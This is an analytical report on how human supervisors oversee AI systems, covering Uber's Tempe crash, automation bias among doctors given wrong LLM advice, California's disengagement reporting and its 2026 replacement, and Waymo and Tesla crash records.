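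Uber had deliberately built in the delay that began 1.2 seconds before impact, to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the safety driver took over. The driver got no alert when the delay began. Once it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The design therefore relied most on the safety driver in the emergencies that left the least time to respond.

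Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

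The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of the woman. That 1.9-second window is longer than the real-car average of 1.14 seconds but slightly shorter than the 2.14 seconds that simulator participants needed when they were watching the road. Some attentive drivers might therefore have braked too late to stop short of her, though they would have hit her at a lower speed or given her time to step clear.

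Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the safety driver, which allowed it to run more cars, and provided a tablet to make logging easier. In the NTSB's view, a second person could also spot hazards, and their presence reminded the safety driver of the job. Logging on the tablet also sometimes required the safety driver to look away from the road.

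Uber banned phones and filmed its safety drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. They caught 18 people breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the true number was probably higher. The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight among the contributing factors.

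When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour, again with two people in each car. It cut the limit on driving time from ten hours per shift to four, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager. Uber also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software so that it retained an object's movement history and allowed for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, although this was a favourable test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

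### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor reviewing an AI's decision usually has minutes or hours, so reaction time matters much less. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If these radiologists had been supervising the AI, between 55% and 80% of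 its errors would have ended in a wrong rating, although some of those ratings would have been wrong without any AI.

Language models produce fluent explanations, which might make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points.

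That gap is an average over all six cases. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the difference comes from doctors losing the help of correct advice. But wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. It adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

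Automation bias also predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. As a result, patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. It also cites a study in which faulty alerts in electronic prescribing software increased prescribing errors.

A supervisor in a clinical trial could do better or worse than these clinicians. The supervisor's main job is to look for errors, which should help. But the researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of the test cases, whereas a doctor reviewing the output of a good AI may go days without seeing one. Most randomised trials have also used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions that arrived while doctors were still questioning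 a simulated patient, and it too found signs of overreliance.

Years of working with AI might also weaken the skills that doctors need to catch its errors. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* discusses the concern that trainees will stop listing possible diagnoses themselves, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion papers and surveys. A trial lasting a few months could easily miss such a slow decline. A hospital could check for it by asking its supervisors to diagnose a set of cases without AI before the trial, and a similar set, also without AI, a year later.

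### Keeping supervisors alert

Warnings about doubtful advice have some experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 doctors with AI training were given six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

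The doctors saw both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light also works only if the other models catch the error. If they make the same mistake, a green light could persuade a doctor who would otherwise have had doubts. Asking the AI to explain its answer is less dependable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

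The evidence for Uber's measures is weaker. Uber introduced the second person, the shorter shifts and the new cameras together, along with lower speeds and new software, so its later record cannot show how much each contributed. Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the safety driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. A camera might well have caught her looking at the phone, but it would be less useful with someone who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

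A second supervisor could greatly reduce the number of missed failures. If two people each miss 20% of failures and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same failure only 4% of the time. Their lapses are probably related, though, since both have watched the same car drive well for weeks and each may count on the other to be watching. The combined miss rate would then be between 4% and 20%.

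Besides measuring m, planted errors could keep a doctor alert, because mistakes would never become so rare that the doctor stopped expecting them. If the doctor approved a prescription with a planted error, the developer would have to withdraw it before it reached a pharmacy. Developers could test safety drivers the same way in a simulator or on a closed track, though the drivers would probably be more alert there than on an ordinary shift.

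A precise estimate of m, the share of errors the supervisor misses, requires many planted errors. If a doctor misses 4 out of 40, the best estimate of m is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. If supervision causes no harm of its own, the AI alone would cause between about 4 and 36 times the harm the trial recorded. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the AI's real ones, or the estimate of m will be too low.

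Clear stop criteria, like the four in Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE, are another common safeguard. With them, supervisors don't have to make a difficult judgement under pressure, and different supervisors' decisions are easier to compare. But the study did not compare doctors who had such criteria with doctors who did not, and a criterion doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't notice that the chat has met it.

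### Stepping in too often

A supervisor who steps in at the slightest doubt will miss few failures, but the developer will learn little about what the AI can handle. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. This rule shows the developer more of the AI's own behaviour but leaves the driver less time to correct it. In the stationary truck example, a safety driver who started to respond one second earlier would have 2.9 seconds instead of 1.9, but would also take over many times when the AI was just about to brake.

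The miss rate therefore depends partly on the supervisor's instructions. Two companies with identical software and equally attentive safety drivers could report very different numbers of takeovers if their instructions differed, and the company with more takeovers might have the safer trial.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases, some with access to a language model and others with conventional resources only. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access evidently made little use of its strengths.

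In a supervised trial, unnecessary corrections can make a good AI look poor. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions and gets 95 right. The supervising doctor corrects four of the five errors but also overrules ten correct decisions. The doctor then agrees with the AI 86% of the time, although the AI is 95% accurate. If all ten unnecessary corrections are wrong, patients receive 11 wrong decisions instead of the five they would have received without the doctor.

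### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

None of these experiments measured m for trained safety drivers on public roads. The medical studies suggest values from about 25%, for the false heart diagnoses, to 80%, for inexperienced radiologists, but they introduced errors and established trust in different ways. The Tempe recordings allow a rough estimate for one distracted driver, who was looking down 34% of the time. She would have missed about a third of any failures that left no time to look up, even if she had caught all the others. An attentive driver would do much better, but a company can't know how many of its drivers are attentive unless it checks its recordings.

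As an AI improves, m may rise, partly through the complacency that the NTSB describes and partly because supervisors get less practice. Suppose a safety driver covers 100 miles per shift. If the car needs an urgent takeover once every 1,000 miles, the driver makes one about every ten shifts. If it needs one every 50,000 miles, the driver makes one about every 500 shifts, or more than two years of full-time work. Most safety drivers would face their first real emergency without the practice that made participants in the simulator studies a second faster.

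As an AI improves, a doctor who disagrees with it also becomes less likely to be right. Suppose a doctor gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, an AI gets 20% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the doctor is right 69% of the time. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the doctor is right in only 16% of disagreements. A doctor who notices this will start to defer to the AI. Deferring will usually be right, but the doctor will catch a smaller share of the few errors the AI still makes.

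## Takeover counts from road tests in California

California has the longest public record of how often safety drivers take over. Starting in 2014, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. The last reports cover the year ending in November 2025, and the California DMV replaced them with a narrower count in April 2026.

### What companies had to report

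*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, sets out the old rule. For cars with a safety driver, companies had to report each time a failure in the technology ended automated driving or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take control immediately. For each event, they gave the type of road, described the circumstances in plain language, and stated who or what had ended automated driving. They also reported how many automated miles each car drove each month. Tests in simulation, on private roads or in other states did not count.

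Under this wording, a safety driver who took over to park at the end of a shift had nothing to report. In less clear cases, such as when a driver braked because a cyclist was wobbling, the company had to judge whether safety had required the takeover without knowing what the car would have done. The California DMV later described the rule more broadly than its text, as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

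### How the reports became a ranking

When the reports came out each year, journalists ranked companies by their test miles per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology. For 2018, Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile and Apple the most. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) noted that Waymo's miles per disengagement had roughly doubled in a year.

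The table combines those figures with 2019 rates from a mirror copy of an article in The Verge, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, and with the last two years' figures from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from software that has since changed greatly, and Cruise no longer runs robotaxis.

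| Company | Reporting year | Test miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2017 | Not given | About 5,600 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 1.26 million | About 11,000 |
| Waymo | 2019 | 1.45 million | About 13,200 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 831,040 | About 12,200 |
| Aurora | 2019 | 13,429 | About 94 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 19,234 |
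| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 60,682 |

Companies criticized the measure even when they did well on it. When the 2019 reports came out in February 2020, Waymo said the measure "does not provide relevant insights", and Cruise called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Aurora, which had a far worse score, called the reports "misguided".

In 2025, Zoox drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, although Waymo was by then giving more than a million rides a month in California. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but chance does not explain the gap, because even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for Zoox is about 39,000 miles per disengagement, twice Waymo's figure. The companies may have differed in their software, routes, safety drivers or reporting, and miles per disengagement can't show which of these explains the gap.

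Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the last figures to argue that Nuro was not ready to supply Uber's robotaxis, because its cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". An average of 646 miles between disengagements doesn't show that. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles. Nuro's average did fall by two-thirds in a year, which is far too much to be chance, but the cause could be harder routes or more cautious safety drivers rather than worse software. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

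### How a safer programme can score worse

Robohub called the disengagement count a "messy statistic" and pointed out that companies differed in what they counted as a disengagement. A company that left out borderline cases got a better score than one that reported them all.

The score also depends on the safety driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the software hasn't changed. That trust can make supervision worse while improving the score. A safety driver who watches television, as the one in Tempe did, makes fewer precautionary takeovers than one who watches the road. A company can also change the score by changing the threshold at which the software hands over control.

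Routes also affect the average number of miles between takeovers. A wide suburban road presents fewer difficulties per mile than a city centre, so a company could raise its average just by adding easy miles.

Suppose Company A's software makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles on city streets and one per 40,000 miles on suburban roads. Company B's software makes dangerous errors twice as often on both kinds of road. Suppose also that every error a safety driver misses causes a crash.

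Company A tests for 100,000 miles, all in the city, and its software makes ten dangerous errors. Its safety drivers take over at the slightest doubt. They catch nine of the errors and take over another 91 times as a precaution. The company has one crash. It reports all 100 takeovers, so its score is 1,000 miles per disengagement.

Company B drives 20,000 miles in the city and 80,000 in the suburbs, and its software makes four dangerous errors in each. Its safety drivers wait until a crash looks imminent. They catch six of the eight errors, and the other two cause crashes. They make only 14 precautionary takeovers. The company decides that safety required just ten of its 20 takeovers, so it reports those and scores 10,000 miles per reported takeover.

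Company B has the worse software and twice as many crashes, but its score is ten times higher. The table shows the comparison with Company B's advantages removed one at a time, on the assumption that precautionary takeovers rise in proportion to errors.

| Programme | Reported takeovers in 100,000 miles | Miles per disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B as reported | 10 | 10,000 | 2 |
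| Company B, reporting every takeover | 20 | 5,000 | 2 |
| The same, driving only in the city | 50 | 2,000 | 5 |
| The same, with safety drivers as cautious as Company A's | 200 | 500 | 2 |
| Company A | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |

Company B's score falls below Company A's only once the reporting, the routes and the safety drivers all match. Nobody outside the companies could adjust the real reports for these differences, because the reports did not show which takeovers a company had left out or what instructions it gave its safety drivers.

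### When driverless cars left the count

A company that tested cars without a driver still had to report disengagements, but it had no safety driver to make precautionary takeovers. Once its cars moved from testing to commercial service, it no longer had to report disengagements.

A company's score could fall as its cars improved, because the reports leave out commercial driverless service. Suppose a company has 20 disengagements in 1 million miles on familiar routes and 40 in 200,000 miles on new ones. Its score is 20,000 miles per disengagement. If it then starts commercial driverless service on the familiar routes, only the new routes remain in the reports, and its score drops to 5,000 even though no car drives worse.

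Consumer Watchdog's 2025 figures for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to about 4.7 million miles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that driverless tests made up 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles driven in 2025. Together, the two figures nearly equal the total, so the ranking probably covers only cars with safety drivers.

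The reports also left out commercial driving, which was a much larger omission. According to the Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove about 9.1 million test miles in the 2023 reporting year (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024) and about 4.5 million in 2024 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). Adding the 2025 total brings the test miles to about 22.6 million. Even if Waymo had driven all of those miles, most of its driving would still fall outside the reports.

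A 2024 California bill, AB 3061, would have required companies to report disengagements in both testing and commercial service. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the industry's trade association urged the governor to veto it, arguing that it would create contradictory standards and duplicate other work. The bill did not become law.

### What researchers learned from the reports

Researchers have mostly used the reports to study why disengagements happen. In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), Zhang, Yang and Zhou adapted a pre-trained language model to extract causes and effects from the companies' descriptions of disengagements from 2014 to 2020, and found statistically significant links between them. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier work that traced most difficulties to errors in perceiving the surroundings,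 locating the car, mapping, planning and control.

These categories can be no more accurate than the companies' short accounts. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the DMV did not require uniform terms for causes, so the researchers had to create their own categories. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that the public data do not show the underlying fault, though someone with the car's logs could find it.

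The review *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study of reports up to November 2018, which found that disengagements started by the software became rarer as companies accumulated miles. Another study found that takeovers started by safety drivers remained frequent, which the review presents as a sign that people still did not trust the cars. But safety drivers also take over when the software makes an error it has not detected. Frequent manual takeovers could therefore mean that such errors were not becoming much rarer, and the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

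The evidence linking disengagements to crashes is weak. One study in the same review found a strong correlation between automated miles and accidents, but a company whose cars drive more miles will usually have more accidents even if the cars are no more dangerous.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* matched disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash records and found 41 disengagements involved in crashes. None resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Reckless behaviour by other road users caused some of them. The reports did not always show whether the car or the safety driver had ended automated driving, and some disengagements in the crash records were missing from the annual reports.

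This doesn't show that software faults are harmless, because a fault that a safety driver corrected in time left no crash to match it with. The companies also wrote the descriptions themselves, and even if every description was accurate, by the rule of three, faults could still account for up to about 7% of such disengagements. A software fault did lead to a crash later. In October 2021, according to the Assembly paper, small rounding errors caused the driving system in a Pony.ai test car to shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. That shutdown would count as one disengagement, the same as a precautionary takeover.

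### The 2026 replacement

The DMV initially planned to collect more disengagement data. Its April 2025 draft would have required monthly reports, according to Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load if new DMV law*. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, asked for quarterly reports instead. Nuro wanted the DMV to drop the measure and focus on stranded cars and hard braking, arguing that the number of disengagements unrelated to safety would overwhelm companies and regulators.

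The DMV accepted the industry's argument that, of the measures being considered, disengagements were the least connected to safety. It removed disengagements from its revised draft in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Alongside crash reports, companies must now submit four kinds of data, monthly for tests and quarterly for commercial service.

| Report | What companies must count | Where it applies |
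|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a safety driver, and commercial systems that rely on a human to take over |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that stop in an active traffic lane and need a person to retrieve or drive them | Driverless tests and commercial service |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), where the speed limit is 35 miles an hour or more | All tests |
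| Miles driven | Miles in automated mode | All tests and commercial service |

The measure in the first row replaces the disengagement count. It is officially called a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. A takeover counts only if the safety driver was responding to such a failure, so the new measure excludes precautionary takeovers made while the system was working properly.

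The new definition may also exclude some of the takeovers that matter most. It refers to a malfunction that prevents the system from doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". In Tempe, Uber's software misjudged a pedestrian while working largely as designed. If the safety driver had braked in time, the takeover would clearly have counted under the old rule, because safety required it. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The DMV could disagree, because the definition also includes "degraded" performance, but the company makes the first decision about what to report.

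SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), a letter from San Francisco's transport agency, raised a similar concern. The agency did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one. It asked to see the reporting forms, which the DMV said would standardise the data. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* does standardise the details, with an exact time, map coordinates and nine numbered causes, such as software, weather and construction. But its instructions do not explain how to decide which takeovers qualify. The form also has no field for who or what ended automated driving, so researchers can no longer compare manual and automatic disengagements as they did with the old reports.

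San Francisco also objected to the limit on braking reports. Almost no roads in the city except freeways have speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, so the agency expected no braking reports from the place where companies had done most of their automated driving in California. It pointed out that slower cars can still kill pedestrians, and asked the DMV to include any hard braking connected with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. The DMV kept the limit, arguing that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public.

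The agency also wanted companies to report miles separately for each county and large city. The final rules require only totals, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for San Francisco, even though the new forms show where each failure happened. The agency was also concerned about public access to the data, because independent researchers had relied on the DMV's earlier openness.

Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. By early December, the DMV did not appear to have published any data in the new format. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so the public record of takeovers may have a gap of almost nine months even if the DMV publishes everything it receives.

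## Crash and injury records of cars tested with a supervisor aboard

Companies have less discretion over what counts as a crash than over what counts as a takeover. Detailed crash records from cars with a supervisor aboard exist for two programmes, Waymo's tests around Phoenix in 2019 and Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin from June 2025. Waymo estimated how many crashes its safety drivers had prevented, but the public record for Tesla contains no such estimate.

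### Waymo around Phoenix

In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area with a safety driver at the wheel. They also drove 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, listed every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. For each time a safety driver took over, they simulated what would have happened otherwise and added any resulting contacts to the list.

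The cars had 20 actual contacts, and another 27 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In two of the 20, the safety driver had taken over before the contact, and the simulation suggested that the crash would have been worse without the takeover. The study counts those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

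| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Share of fatal crashes among human drivers on similar US roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 5% |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 | 24% |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 | 1% |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car | 1 | 2 | 1% |
| Car hit a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Car left the road, rolled over or hit a fixed object | 0 | 0 | 27% |

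Most of the actual contacts were rear-end collisions, but almost none of the simulated ones were. A safety driver can do little about a car coming up from behind, but can brake for a truck that fails to stop at a stop sign. A record of only the actual contacts would therefore leave out nearly all the crossing and turning crashes, which are much more likely to be fatal.

Over the supervised miles alone, the cars made contact 19 times, and the simulation raises the total to 46. The safety drivers therefore prevented 27 contacts, or about 59%. In the masking formula, m is the share they failed to prevent, about 41%. For crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle, the simulation raises the count from two to seven, so the safety drivers prevented about 71% of these, a larger share than of contacts overall.

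None of the 47 contacts reached the two highest classes on Waymo's severity scale, which cover severe and life-threatening injuries. Thirty were too slight for Waymo to expect any injury. Schwall and colleagues say 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about how often the worst crashes would happen. The driverless miles included only one contact, when another car ran into the back of a Waymo. That is even less informative, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one contact every 12,000 miles to one every 2.6 million.

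In the study, 27 simulated contacts came from less than 0.1% of takeovers, which implies that safety drivers took over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 230 miles. In California that year, Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,200 miles. The Phoenix study counted every switch to manual driving, however routine, so its broader definition of a takeover probably explains most of the gap.

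Nearly all the contacts, including the eight most severe, involved a mistake by another road user. One driver ran a red light at 36 miles an hour, and another hit a Waymo from behind at 57 in a 35 mile-an-hour zone. But in the five most severe simulated crashes, a safety driver had avoided the collision or made it milder, handling mistakes that the software could not handle in simulation. Waymo argues that its safety drivers should outperform ordinary ones because they have good driving records and special training and can focus entirely on watching. The study therefore does not show whether an ordinary driver would have crashed.

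The absence of collisions with fixed objects, seemingly the most encouraging result, was still compatible, by the rule of three, with one such collision every 2 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 60 over the 127 million driverless miles they had covered by late 2025. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars because faulty software had led some of them to hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The software and the cities had changed by then, so the fault may not have existed in 2019.

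### What federal crash reports leave out

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies if the driving system was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, so companies must still report a crash if a human took over just before it.

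A company has five days to report a crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The company reports less serious damage monthly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that damage of $1,000 or less must still be reported if the automated car hit something, but usually not if another vehicle hit the automated car.

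These reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because companies don't have to say how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. NHTSA describes the system as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects. It decided against collecting near-misses because of the extra work for companies, so the federal data omit cases where a monitor stops a car just before it hits someone, as well as other dangerous driving that ends without contact. Within weeks of Tesla's launch in Austin, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking erratically, CBS News reported.

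The data also include many bumps that ordinary drivers would never report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded IIHS, notes that companies have more to lose by failing to report, and that a slight knock can damage an expensive sensor. The institute's researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records before comparing the cars with human drivers. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* raises the opposite concern, that the 2025 version of the order does too little about crashes companies fail to report.

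### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla started the Austin service with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). On city streets, Tesla's monitors usually sat in the passenger seat and couldn't steer. Tesla had reported nine crashes by November 2025, 14 when the January 2026 data came out, and 17 by March.

For almost a year, the public knew little more than the type and speed of each Tesla Robotaxi crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep their written accounts of crashes confidential, and Tesla was the only operator of automated cars that asked this for every crash. It argued that it would "suffer financial harm" because competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its reports with the accounts included. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’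 crashes* lists all of the crashes, and every car had a monitor aboard.

| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed (miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stationary or creeping robotaxi | 7 | 0 to 2 |
| A car reversed into a moving robotaxi | 1 | 6 |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 |
| The robotaxi, driving itself, hit something stationary | 6 | 1 to 18 |
| A remote driver hit something stationary | 2 | 8 and 9 |

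Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, acknowledged that the accounts mostly helped Tesla. In more than half of the crashes, someone or something else ran into the robotaxi. The most serious injury was to a monitor whose car was creeping forward at a yield sign when an SUV hit it from behind. Tesla first reported that crash as property damage only and later added that someone had gone to hospital.

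In the six crashes that the software caused or failed to avoid, the robotaxis hit a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a curb. One of the curb crashes followed a burst tyre. The damage was minor, but each car carried a monitor who was there to prevent such crashes and failed to. Some would have been hard to see coming from the passenger seat, where the monitor sat. The car that hit the pole was reversing at 1 mile an hour, and the one that hit the tow truck touched it with its left-hand mirror, on the far side from the monitor.

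The other two crashes happened after the monitor asked for help because the car was stuck or needed directions. In July 2025, a remote driver took control and drove up a curb into a metal fence, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in both crashes, which would be unusual on a city street. If so, the monitor could have braked but may have assumed the remote driver had seen the obstacle.

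### Did they crash more often than people?

In February 2026, news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four or even eight times as often as human drivers. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety reports, the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which is four times as far. Compared with the usual figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, the robotaxis crashed more than eight times as often. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, traces the 57,000-mile figure to Electrek.

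The distance the fleet drove is uncertain. For the period up to November 2025, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* estimated 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's earnings report, while Gioino gives 700,000. Gioino's figures cover only paid miles, but at least two of the 14 reported crashes involved cars driving without passengers. If the cars carried paying passengers for 60% of their miles, the fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in total.

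People also don't report many small crashes to the police. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate of 60% unreported for crashes that only damage property. Twelve of the 14 robotaxi crashes injured nobody. If ordinary drivers had reported 40% of those 12 and both of the injury crashes, the police would have known about roughly seven of the 14.

The monitors shift the estimate in the other direction. They could hardly have stopped other drivers from hitting the robotaxi, but they may have prevented some crashes that the software would have caused. The table's last row assumes that they prevented six such crashes, the same number that they failed to prevent.

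| Calculation | Robotaxi crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 crashes, Tesla's human figure | 17.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| All 14 crashes, police-reported human crashes | 17.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Only crashes people would probably report | 8.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| The same, with unpaid miles added | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| The same, with six prevented crashes added | 6.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

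Leaving out the crashes that others caused would lower the ratio further, but the figures for human drivers also include such crashes, so a fair comparison would have to remove them from both sides.

The human figure is also a national average that includes highways, where cars cover long distances between crashes. In the earlier San Francisco comparison, human drivers' crash rate was at least seven times the national average. If people driving on the same Austin streets crash even three times as often as the national average, their rate is about 6 crashes per million miles, which is between the last two robotaxi rates in the table. So the evidence doesn't show that the robotaxis crashed several times as often as people would have on the same trips.

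The injury count is also too small to show whether the robotaxis were more or less safe than human drivers. At the rate in RAND's figures, human drivers would average about 0.6 reported injuries over 800,000 miles. The robotaxis had two, but human drivers would have two or more by chance in roughly one in eight trials of that length.

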